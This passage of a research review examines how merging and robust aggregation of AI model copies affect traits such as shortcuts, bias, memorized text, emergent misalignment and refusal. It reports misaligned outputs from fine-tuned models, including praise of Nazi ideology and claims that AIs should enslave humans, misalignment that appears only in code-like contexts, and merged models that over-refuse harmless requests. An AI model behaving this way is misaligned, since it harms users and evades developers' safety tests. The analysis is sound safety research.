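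The same paper proposed centered clipping, which limits each update's influence without discarding any. The server starts from a guess, such as the previous round's result, shortens any update's difference from the guess that exceeds a chosen limit, and then averages. With a guess of 1 and a limit of 0.5, the five updates from the beginning give 1.14. With a guess of 0 and the same limit, the four copies at 0 and the specialist at 1 give 0.1, so the specialist contributes half of what it adds to the plain mean. In the test where honest copies had different digits, centered clipping reached 98.8%, the same as the plain mean. But its guarantee covers only up to 10% Byzantine copies, and the developer has to choose the limit well.

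In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the group averages. The averages differ less from each other than the individual updates do, but one Byzantine copy corrupts its group's average, so groups of two can double the share of Byzantine inputs. In the test without Byzantine copies, groups of two raised accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% with Krum, from 80.4% to 95.6% with the median and from 82.6% to 97.3% with the geometric median.

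Allouah and colleagues argue that random grouping makes bucketing unreliable in the worst case. Their alternative, nearest-neighbor mixing, replaces each update with the average of its $K-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. With any of the four rules, this reduces the error to the order of the lower bound. They tested it on handwritten digits, with very different data on each copy and 4 of 17 copies Byzantine. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack.

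| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing is clearly better here, but even the best combination scored 19 points below the 98.0% that the model reached without Byzantine copies, on a task that is normally easy for neural networks.

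Neither kind of mixing does much to help a developer keep a skill that only one copy has. Suppose four copies are at 0 and the specialist is at 1. Averaging in groups of two leaves at most one group average above 0, so the median is still 0. Nearest-neighbor mixing turns the specialist's 1 into 0.25 and leaves the others at 0, so the median is again 0. Mixing helps when many honest copies differ in many ways.

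### When most copies drift the same way

Suppose a weight is 0 in the base model, four of five copies drift to 1, and the fifth stays at 0. This could happen if users of all five rewarded flattery and only one copy didn't change in response. The plain mean is 0.8, but the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median all give 1. These methods adopt the drift in full, and re-synchronization then moves the fifth copy to 1 too, although it was the only one that still behaved like the original.

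This doesn't violate any of the guarantees. They ensure a result close to the mean of the honest copies, and they identify honest copies only by assuming that these are the majority. Counting the drifted copies as Byzantine doesn't help, because no algorithm can guarantee anything once half or more of the copies are Byzantine, as Allouah and colleagues note. Robust aggregation therefore restores agreement with the majority, even when the majority has drifted from the original model.

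A robust rule such as the median can be worse than the plain mean when most copies drift the same way. If 51 of 100 copies drift to 1 and the others stay at 0, the mean is 0.51 but the median is 1, so one merge by the median gives every copy the full drift. Shared drift is more plausible for copies of an assistant than for machines with independent hardware faults, because the copies start from the same weights, often learn by the same method, and may have users who reward the same things.

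However, the majority that matters is a majority in the weights, which may differ from the majority in behavior. For example, if three copies all become more flattering, each by changing a different weight, their changes from the base model might be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median of these changes is (0, 0, 0), so the merge returns the base model and removes a trait that every copy had. If the three changes were useful skills instead, the merge would remove them too. Whether copies that drift alike in behavior also drift alike in their weights is a question for experiments.

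Centered clipping can slow shared drift if its starting guess is the last synchronized model. If that model is at 0 and the limit is 0.5, four copies at 1 and one at 0 average to 0.4 instead of 0.8. But clipping equally slows useful learning that most copies share, and the next round starts from 0.4, so the drift can continue. To stop it, a developer needs a reference that doesn't move with the copies, such as the base model's answers to a fixed set of prompts.

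### Language models and open training networks

Few researchers have tested these rules on language models. *Go With The Flow* (2025), a paper on training language models on machines that may crash, called work on training them with Byzantine machines "non-existent". *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) has since reported a small test, in which 20 workers, 3 of them Byzantine, trained a GPT-style model with about 400,000 weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Each honest worker had a different stretch of the text. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next character, fell from over 60 to between 10 and 12 with every method tested. The paper's proposed method, which combines momentum with steps of fixed length, was the best or close to it in most settings.

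This shows that robust training of a language model is possible, but the model was less than a hundred-thousandth the size of one with 70 billion weights. Passages of Shakespeare also differ from each other much less than legal contracts differ from hospital notes, so the test is weak evidence about specialist copies.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) used the geometric median to combine the scores that language models gave to candidate answers, rather than the models themselves. With eight honest evaluators, the system kept choosing an honest answer until the number of Byzantine evaluators reached seven. Seven of 15 is just under half, but the geometric median offers little protection at that share, because Pillutla and colleagues' bound allows an error 16 times as large as that of the farthest honest input.

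Open training networks are especially vulnerable to Byzantine copies because they let strangers contribute computing power over the internet. The largest ones rely mainly on checking participants and their updates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced the Gauntlet system and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights, averaging the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants in each round. In simulations, a participant's rating fell when its model fell out of sync with the others. The paper found that keeping all copies synchronized was critical, because otherwise the validator, the program that scores participants, couldn't easily compare their updates.

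Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion weights. In each round:

1. The validator applies some of the participants' updates to the model, one at a time, and measures how much each lowers the loss on a small batch of text.
2. It checks whether an update helps more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. If it helps less, the participant gets a negative score, since it may have copied someone else's work.
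3. It combines these results with quick checks on everyone and each participant's past record, and selects the round's contributors.
4. The participants rescale the selected updates relative to their median size and take the plain mean.

Rescaling limits the size of each participant's contribution but not its direction, so the loss test has to catch updates that point the wrong way. If the fifth copy in the original example reported −10 and the system scaled every update to the median size of 1.1, the mean would be 0.66, which is much better than −1.16 but still well short of 1.05.

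The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models' data and training methods differ. A successful open run is also weaker evidence that a defense works than a controlled test, in which researchers choose the number of Byzantine copies and repeat the training without the defense.

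Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, instead verified each participant's software before admitting the participant to the run. This should stop people from running altered code, but it can't establish that the hardware works. The team also measured the effect of absent copies, a much milder problem than copies that send wrong updates, in smaller models with about a billion weights. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part in an average, and it recovered fully once the system removed the failing ones.

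All of this assumes that whoever runs the aggregation is trustworthy. *Giskard* (2026) points out that the operator of a central server effectively controls the training objective and the aggregation rule, and proposes robust aggregation without a central server. Its guarantee, like the others, holds only if the share of Byzantine participants stays below a limit.

The advantage of Gauntlet's loss test over the median and related methods is that it measures an update's effect on the model rather than its distance from other updates. A specialist copy can pass if the test data include its specialty, and a change that most copies share can fail. But loss barely reflects dispositions such as refusal. To catch drift in these, a developer would have to add prompts that measure them to the validator's test and compare each copy's answers with the base model's.

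## Experiments on which behavioral traits survive merging

To find out which behavioral traits survive merging, researchers train copies of a model to have known traits and then merge the copies. The most informative experiments compare a trait that every copy has with one that only a single copy has.

### Shortcuts in a sentiment classifier

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, asked whether averaging could remove unwanted knowledge from a model. They began with shortcuts, which are rules that let a model guess the label without doing the task. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. In part of each copy's data, they inserted made-up tokens into the reviews and set the labels by a rule about those tokens. One rule set the label by the order of two tokens, and another by which of two tokens appeared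 with a third. The other reviews kept their true labels, and a quarter of them got a token that had no bearing on the label.

Zaman and colleagues trained each copy until it followed its rule on more than 95% of test examples. They then tested the copies and their averages on ordinary reviews and on reviews labeled by the rule, where a model that ignored the tokens would be right about half the time.

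The average of two copies trained with different rules still classified ordinary reviews well but lost both rules. In a further experiment, two copies shared one rule and each had one rule of its own. Their average kept the shared rule, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two. This is a good control because the copies had learned all the rules in the same way, and the main difference was whether both copies had them.

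Averaging six copies that had each learned a different rule erased the rules almost completely. Accuracy on each rule fell to about chance, while accuracy on ordinary reviews rose significantly above that of the individual copies. A single model trained on all the data combined still learned most of the rules.

Equal test scores before a merge are also weak evidence that two copies share a trait, because the copies can pass the same test using different skills. Zaman and colleagues merged a copy that had learned the three-token rule with one that had learned a simpler rule, in which a single token decides the label. The simpler rule also gives the right answer whenever the three-token rule applies, so both copies scored perfectly on the three-token test. In merges partway between the two copies, accuracy dropped as one rule replaced the other, and the merged model almost never had both.

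### Social bias and memorized text

Zaman and colleagues next tested a more realistic flaw by training two BERT models to classify tweets. In one model's data, men had written 80% of the tweets labeled positive and women had written 80% of those labeled negative. The other model's data had the same imbalance between young and old authors. The table shows how much each model's predictions differed between the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference.

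| Bias | Biased model | Merged model | Model trained on both datasets | Weight of the biased model in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.3 |
| Gender | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.6 |

Merging removed about two thirds of the bias and lowered accuracy by roughly half a percentage point. But the two rows come from different merges, because Zaman and colleagues chose a separate mixing weight for each bias. A developer can load only one of these merged models, and each also has some of the other parent's bias.

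Training on both datasets together reduced gender bias more than merging did, because combining the data weakens the imbalance. If the two datasets are the same size, men wrote 65% of the positive tweets in the combined set instead of 80%. Combining the datasets doesn't weaken the token rules, so the jointly trained model learned most of them.

In the third experiment, on memorized text, Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. They measured memorization with a ratio that is 1 if the copy predicts the articles no better than the original GPT-2 does, and falls toward 0 as the copy memorizes them.

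| Copies merged | Articles that only one copy saw | Articles that all copies saw | One model trained on all the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The merged models forgot more of the unshared articles as the number of copies grew, but even the average of four copies hadn't forgotten them entirely, since its ratio was still below 1. The merged models remembered the shared articles almost as well as the individual copies did. Zaman and colleagues suggest splitting a dataset among several copies and averaging them to protect personal information, but this would help only with information that appears in one copy's data.

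To explain the pattern, Zaman and colleagues used Fisher information to find which weights each copy relied on. They measured the overlap between two copies on a scale from 0 (entirely different weights) to 1 (the same weights, relied on equally). In two pairs of copies, the overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the shared task of classifying reviews, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the unshared token rules. They conclude that copies store shared knowledge in similar weights and unshared knowledge in different ones.

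The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small given that merging kept one rule and lost another. Fisher information also measures only how much a copy relies on a weight. Training could move a weight in opposite directions in two copies that both rely on it, and averaging would then cancel the changes.

### Merging models with emergent misalignment

Token rules are much simpler than the dispositions of an AI assistant. A closer test case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave broadly. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave illegal advice, praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AIs should enslave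 humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code.

The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A second language model grades each answer for harm and discards incoherent ones. On this test, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 about 50%, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers reached rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports recommendations.

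Two models can therefore learn the same broad trait from different data. Zhou and Rodolà merged LoRA adapters that had learned from bad medical advice with others that had learned from risky financial advice, and as a comparison merged them with a benign adapter. They did this for two base models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the mixture

$$\Delta W(\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{misaligned}}+\lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{partner}}.$$

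Here $\Delta W$ is an adapter's change to the base model's weights, and $\lambda$ is the partner's share of the mix. Zhou and Rodolà rescaled each partner's changes to the same size as the misaligned adapter's so that $\lambda$ would mean the same thing for every partner. The table shows how much broad misalignment the merged model retained.

| Partner's share ($\lambda$) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
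|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, partner also misaligned | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, partner also misaligned | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

With a misaligned partner, 100% would mean that the merged model misbehaved exactly as often as the weighted average of its parents. If the parents gave misaligned answers 40% and 30% of the time, for instance, retention of 95% at an equal mix would mean a rate of 33%. With a benign partner, the baseline is the misaligned adapter on its own. (For Llama at an equal mix, the paper's text gives 0% instead of the 1% in its table.)

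Merging two misaligned models kept between 83% and 96% of their broad misalignment, whatever the mixing ratio. Merging one of them with a benign model in equal parts removed nearly all of it. These results help answer whether copies that drift alike in behavior also drift alike in their weights, a question that robust aggregation left open. Here, the two adapters' changes were at least compatible enough for their average to behave like both parents, although one was trained on medical advice and the other on financial advice.

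*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, by how far each one pushed the model's internal state toward misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

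To check that the heads mattered, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing randomly chosen heads had little effect. Moving the outputs of the three shared heads from one model to another restored, on average, between 59% and 119% of those heads' effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers.

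So the three models had learned partly interchangeable changes in the same places. This makes it more plausible that misalignment from different sources behaves as a shared trait when models are averaged. However, Haseeb and Tahir used only nine prompts for these tests and didn't merge the models. Replacing the five heads also left much of the medical model's misalignment in place.

### Why a merged model can look safer than it is

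Zhou and Rodolà also measured the narrow harm that each adapter had learned directly, such as misaligned answers in medical settings. As they increased the benign partner's share of the mix, the broad misalignment faded before the narrow harm did. In the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm remained when the benign partner made up 40% of the mix.

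Suppose the original model gave bad answers to 40% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. After this merge, the rates would fall to 4% and about 22%. A developer who tested only general questions might wrongly conclude that the merge had nearly fixed the model.

Broad misalignment consistently faded faster than the narrow harm. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two traits in four misaligned models at seven mixing levels each. The models retained significantly more of the narrow harm in 22 of the 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. The Llama models showed the same pattern when merged with either of two other benign partners, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval. The speed of the loss varied more between models. When Zhou and Rodolà mixed in a random adapter with a share of 0.25, the medical Qwen model kept 38% of its broad misalignment, but the financial one kept 87%.

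Averaging shrinks all of an adapter's changes by the same factor, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain why one trait fades faster. Zhou and Rodolà found that the narrow harm was stored more redundantly than the broad trait. They deleted random subsets of each adapter's changes without merging it with another adapter. With 60% of the changes left, the Qwen model kept about 30% of the narrow harm and the Llama model about 20%, but neither kept more than about 10% of the broad trait.

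A related experiment suggests that the standard questions can miss even more. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and benign conversations. Less than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the code in the training data, the rate rose to 25%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22%. Further training a misaligned model on 10,000 benign conversations didn't fully remove the problem either.

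Dubiński and colleagues mixed data instead of merging weights, but their results may help explain Zhou and Rodolà's. Zhou and Rodolà measured narrow harm by moving the eight standard questions into a medical or financial setting, as in "I'm a financial advisor. How do I make a quick buck?" Dubiński and colleagues similarly asked a model trained on poisonous fish recipes how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The narrow harm that Zhou and Rodolà measured may therefore be partly the broad trait, surviving in contexts that resemble the training data.

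A developer who re-synchronizes copies by merging should therefore test the merged model on the subjects each copy trained on, as well as on general questions. This is harder for copies that learn from whatever their users bring them, because the developer may not know which subjects to test.

### How far the misalignment results extend

The effect of merging depends heavily on the adapters' sizes. When Zhou and Rodolà merged the retrieval adapter at its natural size, a share of only 10% removed both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. With the mathematics adapter at its natural size, the narrow harm again outlasted the broad misalignment. A developer who merges copies without matching the adapters' sizes could therefore get a much stronger or weaker effect than the table suggests.

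The merging rule also matters. When the benign partner's share of the merge was 0.1, the Qwen model kept 85% of its broad misalignment under linear merging and 86% under DARE, but only 48% under TIES. TIES also removed more of the narrow harm, so it was more destructive overall, even though it protects unshared weight changes.

Trimming probably isn't the main reason. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's changes, the adapter retained 74% of the broad trait. Keeping a random quarter retained none of it, but part of that loss may come from shrinking the total change. DARE, which deletes changes at random and rescales the rest to compensate, was among the merging rules that weakened the trait least.

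All of these experiments used LoRA adapters, which leave some parts of a model unchanged, and they covered only two families of base models. A language model assigned most of the scores. A second model from another developer and a human who checked 62 answers both agreed well with its scores.

Emergent misalignment may also be unusually easy to remove. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples could at first erase it almost immediately, and argued that the observed misalignment may partly reflect superficial features of the training data. If so, other traits that only one copy has could survive a merge better than emergent misalignment did.

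### Merging several personality traits at once

Copies of an assistant could differ in many dispositions at once. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested how well merging controls several of them together. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 dialogues each, one copy for a high level and one for a low level of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They call each copy's task vector a personality vector.

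The merged models then answered a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o scored each trait from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed closely with those of human raters.

When Sun and colleagues added one vector at a time, they could control the trait precisely by multiplying the vector by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The trait's score and the scaling factor had a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness scores, for example, ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. When they added five vectors at once, one for each trait, the average correlation fell to 0.58. DARE raised it to 0.65. TIES made almost no difference in Llama and lowered the correlation from 0.55 to 0.31 in Qwen2.5-7B.

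Sun and colleagues attribute the loss of control to overlap between the personality vectors, which had a cosine similarity above 0.3, probably because all ten copies had trained on the same kind of personal conversation. But the comparison between single and combined vectors isn't entirely fair. They multiplied single vectors by up to 2.0 but each of the five combined vectors by at most 0.4, because the merged model got worse at following instructions when the factors added up to more than 2.0. A narrower range of factors tends to lower the correlation even if the vectors don't interfere with each other.

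Sun and colleagues' subtraction experiments give better evidence of overlap. Subtracting the vector for low openness should make a model more open. In their table, however, subtracting low-trait vectors lowered the corresponding scores for all five traits, although their text says it raised them. Openness was 4.24 in the original model, 2.28 after they subtracted the high-openness vector and 3.44 after they subtracted the low-openness vector. The models also started to reply that, as AIs, they had no feelings.

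A likely explanation is that the high and low vectors both encode a habit of talking like a person with feelings, so subtracting either one weakens it. If a developer averaged a high-extraversion copy with a low-extraversion copy, their opposite traits should partly cancel, but the shared habit should survive. The merged model would then have an unintended trait from the training data that neither copy is labeled as having.

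A trait that only one model has can survive merging if the developer gives it enough weight. Sun and colleagues combined 1.4 times the high-extraversion vector with 0.6 times the task vector of a model trained to play historical and fictional characters. The extraversion score of the model's Beethoven character rose from 2.4 to 3.9. But the developer has to know which trait to favor and weight it more heavily, rather than averaging the copies equally.

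### Averaging as a filter for what copies share

Together, these experiments support the rule that averaging keeps traits the copies share and weakens traits only one of them has, whether those traits are harmful or useful. Averaging therefore tends to remove drift that is unique to one copy but preserve drift common to all of them. The rule also suggests that averaging could restore a disposition such as refusal if only one copy has lost it, because the loss is then a change unique to that copy.

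The rule doesn't specify how fast an unshared trait fades. The results differ widely from fading in proportion to the trait's share of the mix, which would leave half of it after an equal merge of two copies.

| Unshared trait | Weight of the copy that has it | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment (Qwen) | 0.8 | 62% |
| Broad misalignment (Qwen) | 0.6 | 10% |
| Broad misalignment (Qwen) | 0.5 | 1% |
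| Token rules | 0.17 | about 0% |
| Gender bias | 0.6 | 39% |
| Age bias | 0.3 | 34% |
| Memorized articles | 0.5 | 47% |
| Memorized articles | 0.25 | 18% |

Retention of misalignment falls much faster than the mixing weight, while retention of bias and memorization stays closer to proportional to it. The figures for memorized articles compare the logarithms of the ratios, which roughly measure the drop in loss. This difference between traits may be partly because memorization is measured on a graded scale, whereas an answer counts as misaligned only if it crosses a threshold.

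A simple calculation illustrates how a small change in the weights can greatly change the rate of misaligned answers. Suppose that averaging two models averages the log-odds of a misaligned answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. If one parent gives misaligned answers 40% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time, their log-odds are about −0.4 and −6.9. The average is about −3.7, or a probability of 2.5%. The merged model gives misaligned answers at only 6% of the first parent's rate, although it keeps half of the underlying change. If both parents give misaligned answers 40% of the time, so does the merged model.

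The real models don't follow this curve exactly. At a benign share of 0.1, the curve predicts 65% retention, but Qwen retained 78%. At an equal mix, it predicts 6%, and Qwen retained 1%. Still, the curve shows why a merged model can give no misaligned answers and still contain part of the harmful change. After an equal merge, every copy could start the next round of training with half of that change in its weights, and a little more training in the same direction might bring the behavior back.

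The Qwen results also suggest what might happen when only some of many copies have drifted. If copies with the same drift act in a merge like one copy with their combined weight, plain averaging would leave about 1% of the misalignment when half the copies have it, 62% when eight in ten do and 78% when nine in ten do. This adds to the case for plain averaging over the coordinate-wise median when drift has reached only a small majority of the copies. But the estimate extrapolates from merges of two adapters and assumes that copies with the same drift changed their weights in similar ways.

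## Experiments on refusal and other safety training after merging

If averaging keeps what the copies share, the merged model should still refuse harmful requests that every copy refused. This matters for re-synchronization because a bad merge would weaken refusals in all the copies at once.

### Merging an assistant with a less safe specialist

In an early test, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (*Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, 2024) merged safety-trained general-purpose assistants with specialist models for science, mathematics or biomedicine. All of these models were publicly downloadable at the time. To measure safety, they gave every model 1,733 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful text, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

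They merged the models with TIES, DARE combined with TIES, SLERP (which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line) and LM-Cocktail (a weighted average). They also varied how they chose the mixing factors:

- **Manual search** tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest accuracy in the specialist's subject.
- **Subject questions** lets an algorithm choose the factors that work best on sample questions from that subject.
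- **Subject and safety questions** adds harmful questions, paired with refusals that the parents themselves gave.

The table shows the percentage of safe answers, with the range across merging rules.

| Parents | Manual search | Subject questions | Subject and safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (97.9), OpenBioLLM (48.3) | 82.3–89.3 | 79.8–92.6 | 90.7–96.1 |
| Mistral (91.5), MAmmoTH (64.8) | 72.7–75.1 | 60.6–72.5 | 74.4–78.3 |
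| Mistral (91.6), WizardMath (80.0), MAmmoTH (65.0) | 72.8–76.5 | 48.3–62.3 | 65.3–81.1 |

The Mistral results support the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fairly well, since every merge made without safety questions scored below the mean of its parents. The Llama results don't support it, because every merge scored above the parents' mean of 73.1%. The merges scored 5 to 18 points below Llama 3 but more than 30 points above OpenBioLLM, so one could just as well say that the good model repaired the bad one. The mean is only a rough guide, however, because the parents' mixing factors weren't necessarily equal.

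Some merges were less safe than any of their parents. The worst of the three-model merges gave safe answers to 48.3% of the prompts, compared with 65.0% for its least safe parent. This seems largely due to the choice of mixing factors. With the same parents and merging rule, choosing the factors by manual search gave 72.8% safe answers, and adding safety questions raised this to 81.1%.

Developers who measure only subject accuracy have little warning of such losses. In one Llama merge, Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated biomedical questions with real ones and still used no safety questions. The share of safe answers rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, while biomedical accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 73.8%.

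Hammoud and colleagues also warn that in federated learning, safety could deteriorate further with each round of averaging, but they didn't test this.

### Merging models that all have safety training

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in a control test in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, which already refused harmful requests, separately on five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They then used task arithmetic to merge the fine-tuned models in ten pairs. The merged models gave harmful answers to 0.0% of harmful requests made in plain words.

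Zhe and colleagues got the same result with five other aligned chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hammoud and colleagues had found that merging this model with OpenBioLLM weakened its safety, but when Zhe and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of it, the result gave no harmful answers. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so the comparison isn't exact, but the most obvious difference is in the models being merged. Zhe and colleagues report that their fine-tuned models had all stayed aligned before the merge.

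Merging could have weakened refusals even if the measured rate of harmful answers is 0.0%. The true rate could rise tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and still round to 0.0%. Plain requests are also the easiest kind to refuse.

### Merging an assistant back toward its pretrained model

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from, which had learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. The researchers wanted to make the assistants less overconfident, and they tested safety because they expected merging might dilute it.

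The experiments measured safety with ToxiGen, a test for toxic language on which higher scores are better. The table compares these scores with scores on a test of how well the model follows instructions.

| Instruction-tuned model's share | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, instruction following | Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
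| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0 (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |

When pretrained weights made up only 10% of the merge, Gemma kept 98% of its instruction-following gain from instruction tuning, but only 35% of its ToxiGen gain. Qwen kept none of its ToxiGen gain. If these numbers are right, a merged model could seem to follow instructions as well as before and still have lost most of its safety training.

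Gemma's score fell by 28 points between shares of 1.0 and 0.9 but by only 0.1 between 0.9 and 0.8. It would be strange for a steady change in the weights to cause such an uneven drop, and a difference in how the original and merged models were tested might explain part of it. ToxiGen also doesn't measure refusal. The result is good evidence that dilution can harm safety training, but weak evidence about how much dilution it takes to weaken a model's refusals.

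In Hu and colleagues' experiments, every Qwen merge scored below the pretrained Qwen model on ToxiGen, though only by 1 to 2.5 points. This contradicts their argument that a merge like this is inherently at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download.

They also tested the models' knowledge of subjects that could help someone cause serious harm, such as weapons. The pretrained Gemma model scored 56.2% and the instruction-tuned one 56.4%, and the merges scored slightly higher. Safety training evidently hadn't removed this knowledge, so a merged model that stops refusing still has it.

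### Where the safety training sits

These results are consistent with each other if safety training survives merging when every parent has it and weakens when some parents lack it. This is plausible because, in task arithmetic, the mixing factors scale only the task vectors and leave the base model unchanged.

In Zhe and colleagues' test, the base model $\theta_0$ was already a safe assistant, so its safety training entered the merge at full size whatever the mixing factors were, and only the copies' own changes could damage it. In Hu and colleagues' test, $\theta_0$ was the pretrained model and all of the safety training was in a single task vector $\tau$, so a mixing factor of 0.9 shrank that vector by a tenth.

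Hammoud and colleagues treated the safe assistant as $\theta_0$, but the specialists lacked much of its safety. MAmmoTH gave unsafe answers to 35% of the harmful prompts and OpenBioLLM to 52%. A specialist's task vector therefore included a change away from refusing, and adding part of that vector removed some of the refusals. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment as evidence that merging can ruin safety even when each parent is safe, but Hammoud and colleagues' scores for the specialists don't support that reading.

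Copies of a deployed assistant would usually resemble Zhe and colleagues' models, since the developer would have finished the safety training before the copies separated. But they might not stay that way, because fine-tuning can erode a model's safety even when the data are harmless, as Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeMERGE*. A developer should therefore test each copy's refusals before merging.

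### When refusal survives and recognition doesn't

One experiment fits this explanation less well. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google assistant, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and another to refuse harmful requests written to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two copies with equal weights.

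| Model | Harm graded correctly | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Recognition copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Every merged model still refused harmful requests, even though one parent almost never did, but the ability to grade harm was nearly lost. The merged model refused 81% of harmful requests. It would have refused about 20% if averaging the weights had averaged the log-odds of a refusal, as in the calculation for emergent misalignment. The merged models also kept the refusal copy's excessive caution, refusing 19% to 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model.

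Choudhary and colleagues trace the imbalance to the size of the changes. The refusal copy's changes were four to five times as large as the recognition copy's in every layer. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they weren't just opposites of each other. TIES favors large changes, and where the two copies' changes had opposite signs, it kept the refusal copy's sign 73.5% of the time.

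The result of plain averaging is harder to explain, because averaging halves both copies' changes. Perhaps the refusal training had moved the weights much further than it needed to, so half of that change was enough, whereas recognition needed nearly all of its change. Merging the recognition copy with the unchanged base model would help test this. If recognition collapsed there too, halving the change could by itself explain the loss, without refusal training having overwritten anything. Choudhary and colleagues don't report such a merge.

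One test used equal amounts of training data for both copies. The original refusal copy had trained on about 262,000 examples and the recognition copy on about 9,000, so the test used a new refusal copy trained on 9,000. This greatly reduced the number of large weight changes, but recognition still didn't recover under plain averaging (10.5%), SLERP (10.5%) or TIES (0.4%). Combining DARE and TIES raised recognition to 20.0%, but the refusal rate fell to 29.2%, about the same as the base model's.

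So size probably matters, but it isn't the whole explanation. The new refusal copy also refused less often before the merge, at 77.0%, so the two effects are hard to separate. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this and say the proper test would be to rescale the original task vectors to equal size before merging.

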